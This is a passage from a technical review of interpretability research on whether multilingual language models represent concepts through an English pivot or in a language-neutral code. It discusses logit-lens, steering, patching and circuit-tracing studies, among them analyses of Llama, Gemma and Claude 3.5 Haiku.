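The English signal might also represent a default output language rather than a translation of the content. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested this by copying hidden states between translation prompts in a Gemma 3 model with 34 layers. At layers 15 and 16, a state copied from a prompt for English output switched the answer to English, regardless of which sentence the state came from. The sentence's meaning began to carry over only at layer 17. This order fits a default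 to English better than it fits a translation of the content.

### English words in longer texts

Wendler and colleagues tested one-word answers. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) examined whole sentences and concluded more firmly in favour of English. They had four models each write 720 sentences from short openings and applied the lens as the models wrote. When Llama-3.1-70B continued "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" ("The boat sailed smoothly on the"), the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". The grammatical words "du" and "le" did not appear in English first.

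For each word in the output, GPT-4o judged whether an exact English translation or a close synonym was among the words that the lens had decoded. The share of Mandarin words that met this standard was:

| Model | Mandarin words with an English equivalent in the lens |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 41% |

Aya, trained on 23 languages, had the lowest share, and Gemma, which Schut and colleagues list as trained on English alone, had the highest. Nouns and verbs passed this test far more often than grammatical words.

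The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the percentages, because each layer provides another chance of a match and the matching rules were fairly generous. For example, "turned" counted as an exact match for the Dutch "bleek" ("turned out"). It would help to know how often the French equivalent appears while a model writes Dutch. If it appeared nearly as often as the English word, the lens would be showing words for the same concept in several languages, of which English was the most common. Grammatical words are also harder to match however a model organises languages, because a word like "du" has no single English counterpart.

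### Steering with English vectors

Schut and colleagues' second experiment was an intervention. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states to push its output towards some topic. To make one for love, they take the average hidden state for sentences about love and subtract the average for sentences about hate:

$$v = \bar h(\text{love}) - \bar h(\text{hate}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \gamma v$$

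The number $\gamma$ sets the steering strength. The dataset had 72 target words, with ten sentences per word in each of five languages. Vectors made from each language were tested on prompts in all five, with a second vector added for the output language. A trial succeeded if the target word appeared and the text did not collapse into stuttering.

English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that if concepts are universal, vectors from every language should work about equally well, so they take this result as evidence that models choose their words in an English-centred space.

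The argument assumes that the vectors are equally good estimates. Each one comes from a small number of sentences, so it contains the direction for the topic plus some error. Suppose the model has a fully language-neutral direction $c$ for the topic, of length 1, and that the vector from language $L$ is

$$v_L = c + e_L$$

where the error $e_L$ has length $s_L$ and is at right angles to $c$ and to the other languages' errors. Then

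$$\cos(v_L, c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s_L^2}}, \qquad \cos(v_A, v_B) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + s_A^2)(1 + s_B^2)}}$$

If the error is 0.3 for English and 0.65 for Dutch, the English vector has a cosine of 0.96 with the true direction and the Dutch vector has a cosine of 0.84. Even in a model with no English bias, the English vector would then steer Dutch text better than the Dutch vector. The cosine between the two vectors would be 0.80, about what Schut and colleagues measured between topic vectors from different languages.

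One reason to expect smaller errors for English is that tokenisers split its words into fewer pieces. Llama-3.1-70B uses an average of 1.39 tokens per English target word, 1.80 per Mandarin word and 2.09 per Dutch word. Mixtral uses 1.31 for English and 3.52 for Mandarin. Splitting a word spreads its meaning over several hidden states, which may make the average noisier. English words also vary less in form. The French sentences for "bad", for example, use "mal", "mauvais", "mauvaise" and "mauvaises". English vectors were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer, which could be due to smaller errors or to a pivot.

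Estimation error is unlikely to be the full explanation. Adding a language vector made the topic vectors from different languages more alike, so some of the difference between them is systematic. Using hundreds of sentences per word instead of ten could separate the two explanations. The errors would shrink, so the advantage should shrink too if it came from cleaner estimates, but remain if it came from a pivot.

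Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, used samples of roughly that size to make vectors for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in six languages. They made each vector from, in most cases, 500 figurative and 500 literal examples, and tested the vectors on four models. Across 408 combinations in which the vector came from a different language, the share of outputs with the intended figure of speech rose from 12.1% to 20.4%.

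English vectors had no obvious advantage. In Qwen3-8B, steering English text with English vectors raised the share from 10.2% to 21.9%, while vectors from the other languages raised it to 26.0% on average. Bengali vectors raised it by 18.9 percentage points in other languages, although the model rarely produced figurative Bengali, with or without steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, English vectors did slightly better on English text than vectors from the other languages (23.2% against 22.2%).

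Liu and colleagues also averaged the vectors from all the other languages. This average worked at least as well as a language's own vector, and removing the shared direction from the language's own vector left a remainder that worked worse. The error model predicts this, because independent errors partly cancel when averaged. Five vectors with errors of 0.65 would average to one with a cosine of 0.96 to the true direction, as good as the English vector in the example above.

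Liu and colleagues' results don't refute the English advantage that Schut and colleagues found, because the two studies used different models and tested different behaviours (writing in metaphors and choosing the word "animal"). But they do show that such an advantage isn't a general feature of steering across languages. Schut and colleagues' steering experiment is therefore weaker evidence for a pivot than it first appears.

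### Three readouts of the same hidden states

The dispute so far concerns how to interpret English readings, but Bayazit and colleagues found that other methods of reading the same hidden states often don't indicate English. They compared the plain logit lens with two alternatives on up to 12 models, from GPT-2 to the highly multilingual Apertus-8B, and up to 27 languages.

The tuned lens learns an adjustment for each layer, which turns the hidden state into a prediction of the final one before applying $U$:

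$$P_j = \operatorname{softmax}\big(U(A_j h_{n,j} + b_j)\big)$$

Training sets $A_j$ and $b_j$ so that the result matches the model's eventual output as closely as possible.

The geometric probe ignores words altogether. At each layer, it fits a bell-shaped cloud (a Gaussian distribution, $N$) to the hidden states that texts in each language produce, with a centre $\mu_\ell$ and a spread $\Sigma_\ell$. It then works out which cloud a new hidden state most probably belongs to:

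$$q(\ell \mid h) = \frac{N(h; \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k N(h; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}$$

Bayazit and colleagues compared a geometric probe with two lenses, one plain and one tuned, on 882 exam questions in ten languages other than English. For each lens, they generated short continuations from intermediate layers and ran a language identifier on them. In the later layers, the tuned lens results agreed with the geometric probe rather than the plain lens, and the tuned lens continuations tended to be in the language of the question.

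They also measured how often the plain lens and the geometric probe gave the same top language for sentences in 21 languages, using copies of OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B saved at different points in training. Agreement remained low for both models from about 210 billion training tokens to about 4 trillion, and was especially low for Apertus.

It would be a mistake to settle this by counting readouts, because the two that favour the question's language have their own biases. Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided the tuned lens because it removes the signal they were looking for. If a middle layer represents "flower" and the model will eventually write 花, the tuned lens learns to turn "flower" into 花. Bayazit and colleagues think this may partly explain their own results.

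The geometric probe could also miss a pivot because it learns to recognise Turkish at layer 20 from whatever hidden states Turkish text produces there. If the model had already translated that text into an English representation, with a marker to answer in Turkish, the probe would learn to label this combination Turkish. The probe can also only assign labels from a fixed list of languages. In Apertus, when it assigned a language other than the prompt's, that language was almost never English. Apertus might be pivoting through several languages, but its hidden states could also lie between the clusters for different languages, so that the probe assigns whichever is slightly nearer.

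The plain lens does detect a real difference between models. On translation tasks that didn't involve English, English words had relatively high probability in Llama-2, lower in Aya-23 and lower still in Apertus, which also does better on multilingual exams than the other two. Zhong and colleagues, cited by Schut and colleagues, similarly found that models trained heavily on Japanese were centred on Japanese. The lens results therefore reflect the dominant language in training. But either a pivot through that language or a neutral code biased towards it would produce this pattern, and Bayazit and colleagues point out that the readouts can't be checked against a known correct answer.

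### A language label beside a shared concept

Basirat also used geometry but reached the opposite conclusion to Schut and colleagues, that BLOOM and mGPT mostly keep their languages apart. He used 1,000 sentences in each of 21 languages. The results were more mixed for mBERT and XLM-R, older models that fill in missing words instead of writing text from left to right. In those two, information about the language peaked in the early layers, declined through the middle and rose again near the top.

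To test for a pivot, he used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, to measure how much each language's hidden states differed from the English ones. He expected the divergence to fall in the middle layers if the models translated everything into English, but in BLOOM and mGPT it rose there to several thousand. This result is hard to reconcile with a pivot in which French hidden states simply become English ones.

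It is much less of a difficulty for shared concepts. Imagine hidden states with only two numbers, the first for size (−1 for small, 1 for large) and the second for language (0 for English, 5 for French, 10 for Chinese):

| Word | Size | Language |
|---|---|---|
| small | −1 | 0 |
| petit | −1 | 5 |
| 小 | −1 | 10 |

A probe that reads the second number will identify the language every time, and a plot of many such words will show three separate groups. But a component that reads only the first number treats all three words alike. The model could find the opposite of each word by changing the first number from −1 to 1 and keeping the second the same.

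The KL divergence can be enormous in such a case. If two languages' hidden states form clouds of the same shape, with a spread $\sigma$ along one direction and centres a distance $\delta$ apart in that direction, then

$$\text{KL} = \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

When the gap is 100 times the spread, the divergence is 5,000, even if subtracting the language label would make the two clouds coincide exactly. A large divergence could therefore come from a strong label without any difference in the concepts. An English pivot with a label for the output language would also pass this test.

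BLOOM is another reason not to equate separate regions with separate circuits. It formed distinct regions for German, Finnish and Swedish, although these were not among its training languages. It is very unlikely to have learned a separate mechanism and store of facts for each of them. The regions more likely reflect obvious differences in spelling and vocabulary, which any text in an unfamiliar language would have.

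Schut and colleagues tested the idea of a label more directly, with questions about capital cities. They supposed that the hidden state for "capital of Canada" is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for English, and that the Dutch version has the same Ottawa part with a Dutch one. A mixture of the two should then keep the fact and blend only the languages:

$$\alpha h_{\text{Dutch question}} + (1-\alpha) h_{\text{English question}} = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha) h_{\text{English}}$$

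When Schut and colleagues put such mixtures into the models, accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages. If the models had encoded Ottawa in unrelated ways for the two questions, we would expect a half-and-half mixture to do worse than either. The models also tended to answer these mixtures in English, which Schut and colleagues count as further evidence of an English-centred space. It could equally be a bias towards English as the output language, since the fact survived the mixing in either language.

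### Hidden states crowded into a few directions

Another problem for geometric methods is anisotropy. Hidden states cluster in a narrow cone rather than spreading evenly in all directions, and most of their variation may lie along a few directions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined this problem in 21 models from five families.

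In the models that Holmström and colleagues studied, the average cosine between two randomly chosen hidden states ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers with the most apparent sharing. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a part common to all of them, of length $m$, and an individual part of length $x$ at right angles to it and to the other individual parts. The average cosine is then

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + x^2}$$

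which is 0.99 when the common part is ten times as long as the individual part. In such a model, a French sentence and an unrelated Chinese one would look almost identical. High similarity between translations is therefore no evidence of shared meaning unless it exceeds the similarity between sentences that have nothing to do with each other. Steering vectors largely avoid this problem, because subtracting one average from another removes the common part.

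A subtler failure affects methods that first simplify the hidden states. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest. Holmström and colleagues tested a measure by Shani and Basirat that keeps 98% of the variation, fits a cloud to each language and counts the tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own. A high count looks like extensive sharing. They compared it with interlingual local overlap, which uses the full hidden states and checks how often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages:

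| Model | Tokens closer to another language's cloud | Local overlap (0 to 1) | Directions kept | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 0.63 | 2 | 67% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 79% | 0.40 | 2 | 60% |
| XGLM-4.5B | 3% | 0.44 | 1,702 | 55% |
| OPT-6.7B | 3% | 0.15 | 3,477 | 41% |

The last column gives average accuracy on five tasks in languages other than English, after training on English examples of those tasks. By the cloud measure, the multilingual XGLM shares as little as OPT, whose training text was mostly English. But XGLM is much closer to BLOOM in both local overlap and task accuracy.

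The high counts are also misleading. In every model with a high count, the measure kept only two directions at the layer where the count peaked. Holmström and colleagues trained one probe to identify the language from the directions the measure kept, and another to do so from those it discarded. At the layers with high counts, the first did no better than chance, while the second was right 96–99% of the time. The languages were still distinct in the hidden state, but the measure had discarded the part that distinguished them.

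This bears on the disagreement between the other geometric studies. Basirat described BLOOM's languages as mostly separate, whereas the cloud measure suggests that most tokens in a larger BLOOM model look more like another language than their own. Both descriptions could fit a model that keeps its language labels in directions with little variation. Before measuring the hidden states, Basirat reduced them to fewer directions that kept at least 95% of the variation, and Bayazit and colleagues' geometric probe kept 98%. Some of the language mixing that this probe finds in the early and middle layers might come from discarding the other directions. This is only a possibility, because their models do not overlap with those of Holmström and colleagues.

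Holmström and colleagues recommend local overlap as the main measure of sharing. Its rank correlation with accuracy in other languages was 0.90, and it was the only one of their four measures to remain a significant predictor within model families. But even this measure can't distinguish a language-neutral code from translation into English, because either could give a French token Chinese neighbours.

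## Swapping concepts between translation prompts

The closeness of a French and a Chinese hidden state doesn't show that the model can use one in place of the other. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether it can, using activation patching to move hidden states between translation prompts. Their main model was Llama-2-7B, where Wendler and colleagues had found English words in the middle layers.

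### A book in a prompt about a lemon

The experiment uses two prompts with the same format but different languages and different words. One gives five German words with their Italian translations and then "Buch" (book), so the answer should be "libro". The other gives five French words with their Chinese translations and then "citron" (lemon), so the answer should be 柠檬. Both prompts stop at an opening quotation mark, where the model has to write the answer. The patching works as follows:

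1. Run the model on the book prompt and save the hidden state of the final quotation mark after layer $j$.
2. Run the model on the lemon prompt as far as the same layer.
3. Replace the hidden state of its final quotation mark with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the probability of "lemon" and "book" in both Italian and Chinese.
5. Repeat this for each of the 32 layers.

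If $n$ and $n'$ are the positions of the final quotation marks in the lemon and book prompts, the third step is

$$h^{\text{lemon}}_{n,j} \leftarrow h^{\text{book}}_{n',j}$$

Nothing else changes, so the later layers can still read "citron" and the French–Chinese examples. Dumas and colleagues did this for 200 pairs of prompts and found a clear pattern:

| Layer of the swap | Most likely answer | Concept | Language |
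|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | limone | Lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | libro | Book | Italian |

Up to layer 11, the swap makes no difference. Neither does inserting a state from a nonsense prompt with random words and languages in the same format, so the state at these layers probably just marks where the answer should go. From layer 12, it also carries the instruction to answer in Italian, but not yet the concept of a book, so the model still translates "citron" and gives the answer in Italian instead of the language its prompt specifies. The state starts to carry the concept of a book at around layer 16.

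The middle phase was less pronounced in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. These models may compute the language and the concept at closer to the same time.

### Why the layers leave two hypotheses open

Llama-2 seems to determine the output language before the concept, but this doesn't show that its concepts are independent of language. The swap never made 书, the Chinese word for "book", the likely answer, because by the time the copied state contains the concept of a book, it also contains the instruction to write Italian.

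Dumas and colleagues considered two hypotheses. If concepts and languages are independent, the hidden state for "Buch" has a part for the concept and a separate part for German:

$$z_{\text{Buch}} = z_{\text{book}} + z_{\text{German}}$$

If a model represents concepts independently of language, it can pass a concept to whichever stage writes the output language. If the two are entangled, the model can't separate the concept from the German word "Buch", so it needs a different mapping from each language to every other. Ten languages would require 90 mappings, compared with ten output stages for independent concepts. Either kind of model could determine the output language before the concept, so both fit the layer pattern.

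To get the model to write 书, the researchers moved the swap to the word's last token, replacing the hidden state for "citron" with the one for "Buch" at layer $j$ and every later layer. The model gave 书 a high probability when the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier. After that, the hidden state of the final quotation mark already contains the information it needs from the word.

This shows that the model can use a state from a German-to-Italian prompt when processing a French-to-Chinese one. But an entangled model could do the same by applying its German-to-Chinese mapping to the code for "Buch".

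### Averaging a concept over five languages

The deciding test replaces the state for "Buch" with an average. Dumas and colleagues took the states for "book" from five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as the output languages. They inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If concepts are independent of language, the average is

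$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_i = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

where $z_{\ell_i}$ is the part for input language $i$. The concept survives intact, so the model should still be able to write 书.

If concepts and languages are entangled, the average is a mixture of five different codes. If those codes have equal lengths and are at right angles, the mixture has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, with each of them. The model has no mapping for this mixture, so the probability of 书 should fall.

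In fact, it rose, as it did in Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-1.5-7B and Aya-23-8B. Dumas and colleagues compare the average to a majority vote, in which the other languages can outvote one that leads the model to the wrong concept. They also averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words and found no improvement, so the gain seems to come from combining languages, not just from averaging.

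One problem is that Chinese was both an input language in the average and the output language of the test, so the average included a state for 书 itself. An entangled model might rely on that fifth of the average because it was the only part already in the right language. The German-to-Italian control doesn't test this possibility.

Translation is also a special task because it requires the model to connect two languages. A model could keep its languages apart most of the time and connect them only when a prompt asks for a translation.

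Another experiment by Dumas and colleagues answers both worries fairly well. They gave the model dictionary-style prompts, such as "apple" followed by "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", none of which asked for a translation. For one test, they averaged the states for a word from Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish prompts, leaving out French, and inserted the average into a French prompt. The resulting definitions were about as close to the reference definitions as those the model wrote without patching, or closer.

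Together, these results are strong evidence that concepts are not entangled with each input language, at least for simple nouns. They also make wholly separate circuits for each language very unlikely for these words, because a separate French circuit could not use an average of Korean and Finnish states.

### A pivot would also survive the averaging

Neither of the two hypotheses mentions a pivot language. Suppose Llama-2 turns every input word into an English code, $e_{\text{book}}$, and also keeps a label for the input language. The average is then

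$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_i = e_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

This is the previous equation with $e_{\text{book}}$ in place of $z_{\text{book}}$. Averaging five copies of an English code leaves it unchanged, so if the model uses English as a pivot, it should still write 书.

Pivoting through English would also produce the improvement. If each of the five languages leads to the right English code 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority will be right 94% of the time. The calculation is the same if the codes are language-neutral.

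Dumas and colleagues call a concept "language-agnostic" if its code does not depend on the input language. An English code that the model uses for every input language would meet that definition. The averaging test therefore rules out concepts entangled with each input language, but its result is consistent with both a pivot language and language-neutral concepts.

The choice of words makes these two especially hard to tell apart. The concepts came from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English, a simplified form of English, so each has a simple English name. Toy systems B and C were also nearly identical when English words matched concepts one to one. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only very simple concepts and no language-specific ones, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

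### Words that English would merge

A better test would use distinctions that English words don't make. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis, 2016) provides a small precedent. Davis had heard that Google Translate always went through English, but found that it correctly translated the Spanish "ellas" (a feminine "they") as the French "elles". Going through the English "they" would have lost the gender, so he concluded that the claim could not be entirely true. From French to Spanish, however, the system translated "elles" as the masculine "ellos", as we would expect if it did go through English.

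Words for siblings would suit concept patching well. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022) gives machine translations of "My brother is three years younger than me" into several languages. Hungarian, Japanese and Mongolian have separate words for elder and younger brothers, and all three translations used the word for "elder brother", which made the sentences absurd. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (2023) reports a similar mistake in Javanese, where "my sister is ten years older than me" was translated as a statement about a younger sibling.

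A researcher could average the states for "elder brother" in Hungarian and Mongolian and insert the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If the code distinguishes elder from younger, the model should write 哥哥 (elder brother). The same test with "younger brother" should give 弟弟. Both tests are needed because a model whose pivot merged the two could still be right half the time by always writing 哥哥. Success with both would rule out a pivot whose codes are as coarse as the English word "brother". As with the two Chinese words for "short", a pivot with finer English codes could still produce both results.

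Grammatical gender offers another test. The Spanish "me sentí alienada" shows that the speaker is a woman, but the English "I felt alienated" does not. *Gender Lost In Translation*, a 2023 study, compared translation through English with direct translation by a multilingual system. On sentences like this one, the gap in accuracy between masculine and feminine forms was only slightly smaller with direct translation, which suggests that the effect of losing gender information through English may be hard to detect.

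Outputs provide some evidence that English meanings affect how Llama models interpret foreign words. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) collected the meanings these models gave for 100 words in nine languages. Of the meanings wrong in the foreign language, about 70% were right for the English word. As with the baseball bat, English could have this influence without being a pivot. It would also help to know how many of the wrong meanings were right in, say, Spanish.

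### Negation and whole sentences

Research on more complicated meanings also points to representations shared across languages. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied negation, which English expresses with "not" and French with "ne" and "pas" on either side of the verb. For each of four languages, they took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were negative. They used these pairs to make a steering vector for negation.

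In six models, the English vector was tested on English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences. Depending on the model and language, adding it made 48–100% of affirmative sentences come out negative in translation, and subtracting it made 77–99% of negative sentences come out affirmative. These percentages count only translations that also kept the rest of the sentence's content and were in the right language.

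The models therefore share something about negation between languages with quite different grammar. But every translation in the main experiments was from or into English, and an English code for "not" would give the same results.

*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation for whole sentences. Across 20 translation directions, one small set of attention heads specialised in the target language and a different set in preserving the sentence's meaning. Silencing either set mainly disrupted its part of the task. This supports the idea that models handle language and content separately, although they could still represent the content in an English code.

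### When sharing appears during training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) applied concept patching to a small model, EuroLLM-1.7B. They had 26 checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training. English made up half of the data for the first 90% of training. French and Spanish made up around 6% each, and Estonian and Finnish around 1%.

They used 256 pairs of nouns and checked the model's whole answer, since looking only at the first token might confuse "organ" with "organizer". They compared four conditions:

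| Condition | State inserted into the translation prompt |
|---|---|
| Other languages | An average that excludes English and both languages of the prompt |
| English copying | A state from a prompt that asks the model to repeat an English word |
| Same languages | A state from another prompt with the same two languages |
| No patching | None |

For most language pairs, accuracy with the average from other languages was similar to or better than in normal translation throughout training. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts arise early. The comparison is less demanding at the very start, when the model often copied words instead of translating them. The later results largely remove the worry about Chinese in the original experiment, although the average used for Chinese output still included Cantonese, which is closely related. The averages used for English and Russian output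 had no such overlap.

Patching helped most when the output language was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian. The input language mattered much less than in normal translation, as we would expect when the inserted state replaces the model's own representation of the word. Patching was less successful for rare words. For French and Spanish inputs, it gave worse results than normal translation on the least frequent words.

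The English copying condition helps test whether EuroLLM uses English as a pivot. If it works in an English code, reading an English word should produce the cleanest version of that code. English states worked best at first when the output was English, but for Chinese and Russian output they did no better than the average from other languages, and sometimes worse.

This is some evidence against a pivot, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The average combined dozens of language pairs (42 when the prompt was French to English), so its errors had more chance to cancel than those of a single English state. The English state also came from a prompt about copying, not translating. Averaging English states over many kinds of prompt would be fairer.

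In OLMo-2-7B, whose training data were meant to be English and included other languages mostly by accident, English states generally worked better than the average from other languages, especially early in training. The difference was much smaller in the highly multilingual Apertus-8B, so the shared code may be closer to English in some models than in others. Harrasse and colleagues also found shared middle layers in a model trained without any English.

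### What the improvement consists of

Körner and colleagues also had native speakers examine the patched answers in English and Chinese, and some of those in Russian. Part of the apparent improvement in translation came from the model choosing a different meaning of an ambiguous word. Without patching, the model might translate the French "avocat" as "avocado" instead of the expected "attorney". With patching, it chose "attorney", because few other languages use the same word for both. Similarly, the model copied the French "tour" unchanged into English without patching, but translated it as "tower" with patching.

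Averaging may therefore raise accuracy by removing one language's ambiguities from the concept, rather than by producing a better version of it. An English pivot could benefit in the same way, since English has different words for an attorney and an avocado.

More of the wrong answers were partly right, such as "drink" for "liquor" or "dress" for "skirt", than completely wrong, such as "sheep" for "aunt". The averaged states seem to contain much of a word's meaning even when the model doesn't produce the exact word. This would be surprising if the states were incoherent mixtures of unrelated codes.

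### The opposite order in factual recall

Fierro and colleagues found that language and concept seem to appear in the opposite order when models recall facts. They copied the final token's state from an English prompt, such as "France's capital is", into a Spanish prompt about France's official language. When they did this in the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM-9B, the models often named the capital, but in Spanish. The copied state already carried the relation "capital of", but not yet the instruction to answer in English. In mT5, which has separate parts for reading input and writing output, the relation and the language appeared at about the same time.

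The two results are compatible because the relation and the answer are different things. "Capital of" specifies what to do with France, much as the translation examples specify what to do with "Buch". In both studies, the model determined the output language before the final token's state contained the answer (Paris or the concept of a book).

This counts against a pivot in which the model finds the answer in English and only then determines the output language. If XGLM and EuroLLM worked that way, the copied state at some layers should contain Paris but no output language. Inserting that state into a Spanish question about Germany's capital would then produce "París", which Fierro and colleagues rarely saw. But their results would also fit a pivot in which the model determines the output language first, finds the answer in English and then translates it.

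## Tracing antonyms through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Copying a whole hidden state from one prompt to another moves everything in it at once. If researchers can break the state into features, they can change the concept and the language separately, and trace which features lead to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues did both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The toy systems perform the same task, so each organisation's predictions are fairly easy to state.

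### From features to a graph

To find features and trace their effects, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. It uses a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If $x^\ell$ is a token's hidden state at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

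$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^k$$

JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training pushes $\hat y^\ell$ towards the real MLP's output and penalises the transcoder for using many features. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them.

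Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model", which by itself is a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the features failed to reproduce and fix the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, at their original values. The outputs then match exactly, but they point out that the mechanisms may still differ, as in the toy systems. The replacement model therefore provides a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers have to test by intervening on the original.

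With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is easy to calculate. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and is connected to feature $t$ with weight $w_{s \to t}$, its contribution to $t$ and the total input to $t$ are

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a feature for saying "large" has a threshold of 4, and receives 3 from an antonym feature and 2 from a smallness feature. The total of 5 activates it, but neither contribution would be enough alone. An attribution graph shows the features as points and these contributions as arrows. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, which typically removes nine-tenths of the points and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

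Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The antonym prompts are in that quarter, so they show that Haiku can work in a certain way but not how often it does.

### Three swaps

The three graphs are very similar. In each, features for small size are active on the word "small", "petit" or 小. Features for antonyms and for the language of the text are active on the opening quotation mark, where the answer should begin. Together, these features activate features for saying "large", which lead to the right word in each language.

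Lindsey and colleagues then changed the parts one at a time in Haiku itself:

1. They suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features from an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small". Haiku gave a synonym in the language of each prompt.
2. They replaced the smallness features with heat features, again from an English prompt. Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
3. They replaced the features that detect one language with those for another. Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

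The three organisations make these predictions:

| Swap | Separate circuits | Pivot language | Language-neutral concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym to synonym | Synonym in English only | Synonym in all three languages | Synonym in all three languages |
| Small to hot | Opposite of "hot" in English only | Opposite of "hot" in all three languages | Opposite of "hot" in all three languages |
| One language to another | No sensible answer, because the new circuit has no word to work on | Same concept, new language | Same concept, new language |

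Haiku matched the last two columns each time. Wholly separate circuits are therefore very unlikely for this task, but the swaps are consistent with both of the other organisations. In its summary of the research, Anthropic asks whether separate French and Chinese versions of Claude run in parallel or whether there is "some cross-lingual core inside", a description that would also fit a pivot language.

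The first two swaps are particularly easy for a pivot to pass because the new features came from English prompts. A harder test would take features from Chinese prompts about 矮 (short in height) and 短 (short in length) and insert them into a French prompt. A pivot with a single code for "short" would give the same French answer both times, whereas a model that represented the two meanings separately could answer "grand" for 矮 and "long" for 短. As before, a pivot with finer English codes could also do this.

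### Six times the normal strength

To make the model produce synonyms instead of antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their activation in the original synonym prompt. An intervention this strong might work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. But the model gave a suitable synonym in three languages, which seems unlikely to result from a general disturbance.

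The answer also changed at a similar point in each language, at about four times the normal activation. If the English features fitted badly into the French and Chinese computations, we would expect French and Chinese to need higher activation than English. The need for extra activation seems to have another cause, perhaps that the features capture only part of how the model represents "synonym".

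The graph also can't fully explain an important step, turning "small" into "large", which corresponds to the table of opposites in the toy systems. The antonym features seem to do this largely by changing which tokens the model attends to, but the method fixes attention in advance and can't explain it. The swaps partly make up for this, since features from an English prompt affected the result of this step in all three languages. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to add explanations of attention to these graphs.

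### Active features and influential ones

Lindsey and colleagues call the features for smallness, antonyms and largeness language-independent because texts in many languages activate them, and because 20 of the 27 features in the multilingual groups were active in all three prompts. But only 10 of the 27 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so the features that mattered most to the answer varied considerably between languages.

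Neither figure rules out a pivot, and the lower one may exaggerate the difference between languages. Pruning removes a feature whose influence falls just below the cut-off, even if it has the same function as in the other languages. About half of the 20 features survived in all three graphs, as we would expect if each had an independent 79% chance of surviving in each graph ($0.79^3 \approx 0.49$). The higher figure may exaggerate the sharing, because an active feature need not affect the answer.

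To see whether languages share features beyond a few prompts, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on English paragraphs about many topics with those active on their French and Chinese translations. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. This overlap was highest in the middle layers, while features near the model's input and output were highly language-specific. The overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French.

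This measure rises with the length of the text. Longer texts may activate more features unrelated to meaning, or the model may build a fuller representation as it reads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) considers both explanations and reports preliminary results that favour the second. The last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences, while the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs shared fewer. Sharing may therefore be weaker in short prompts like the antonym questions than in longer texts.

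### English as the default output

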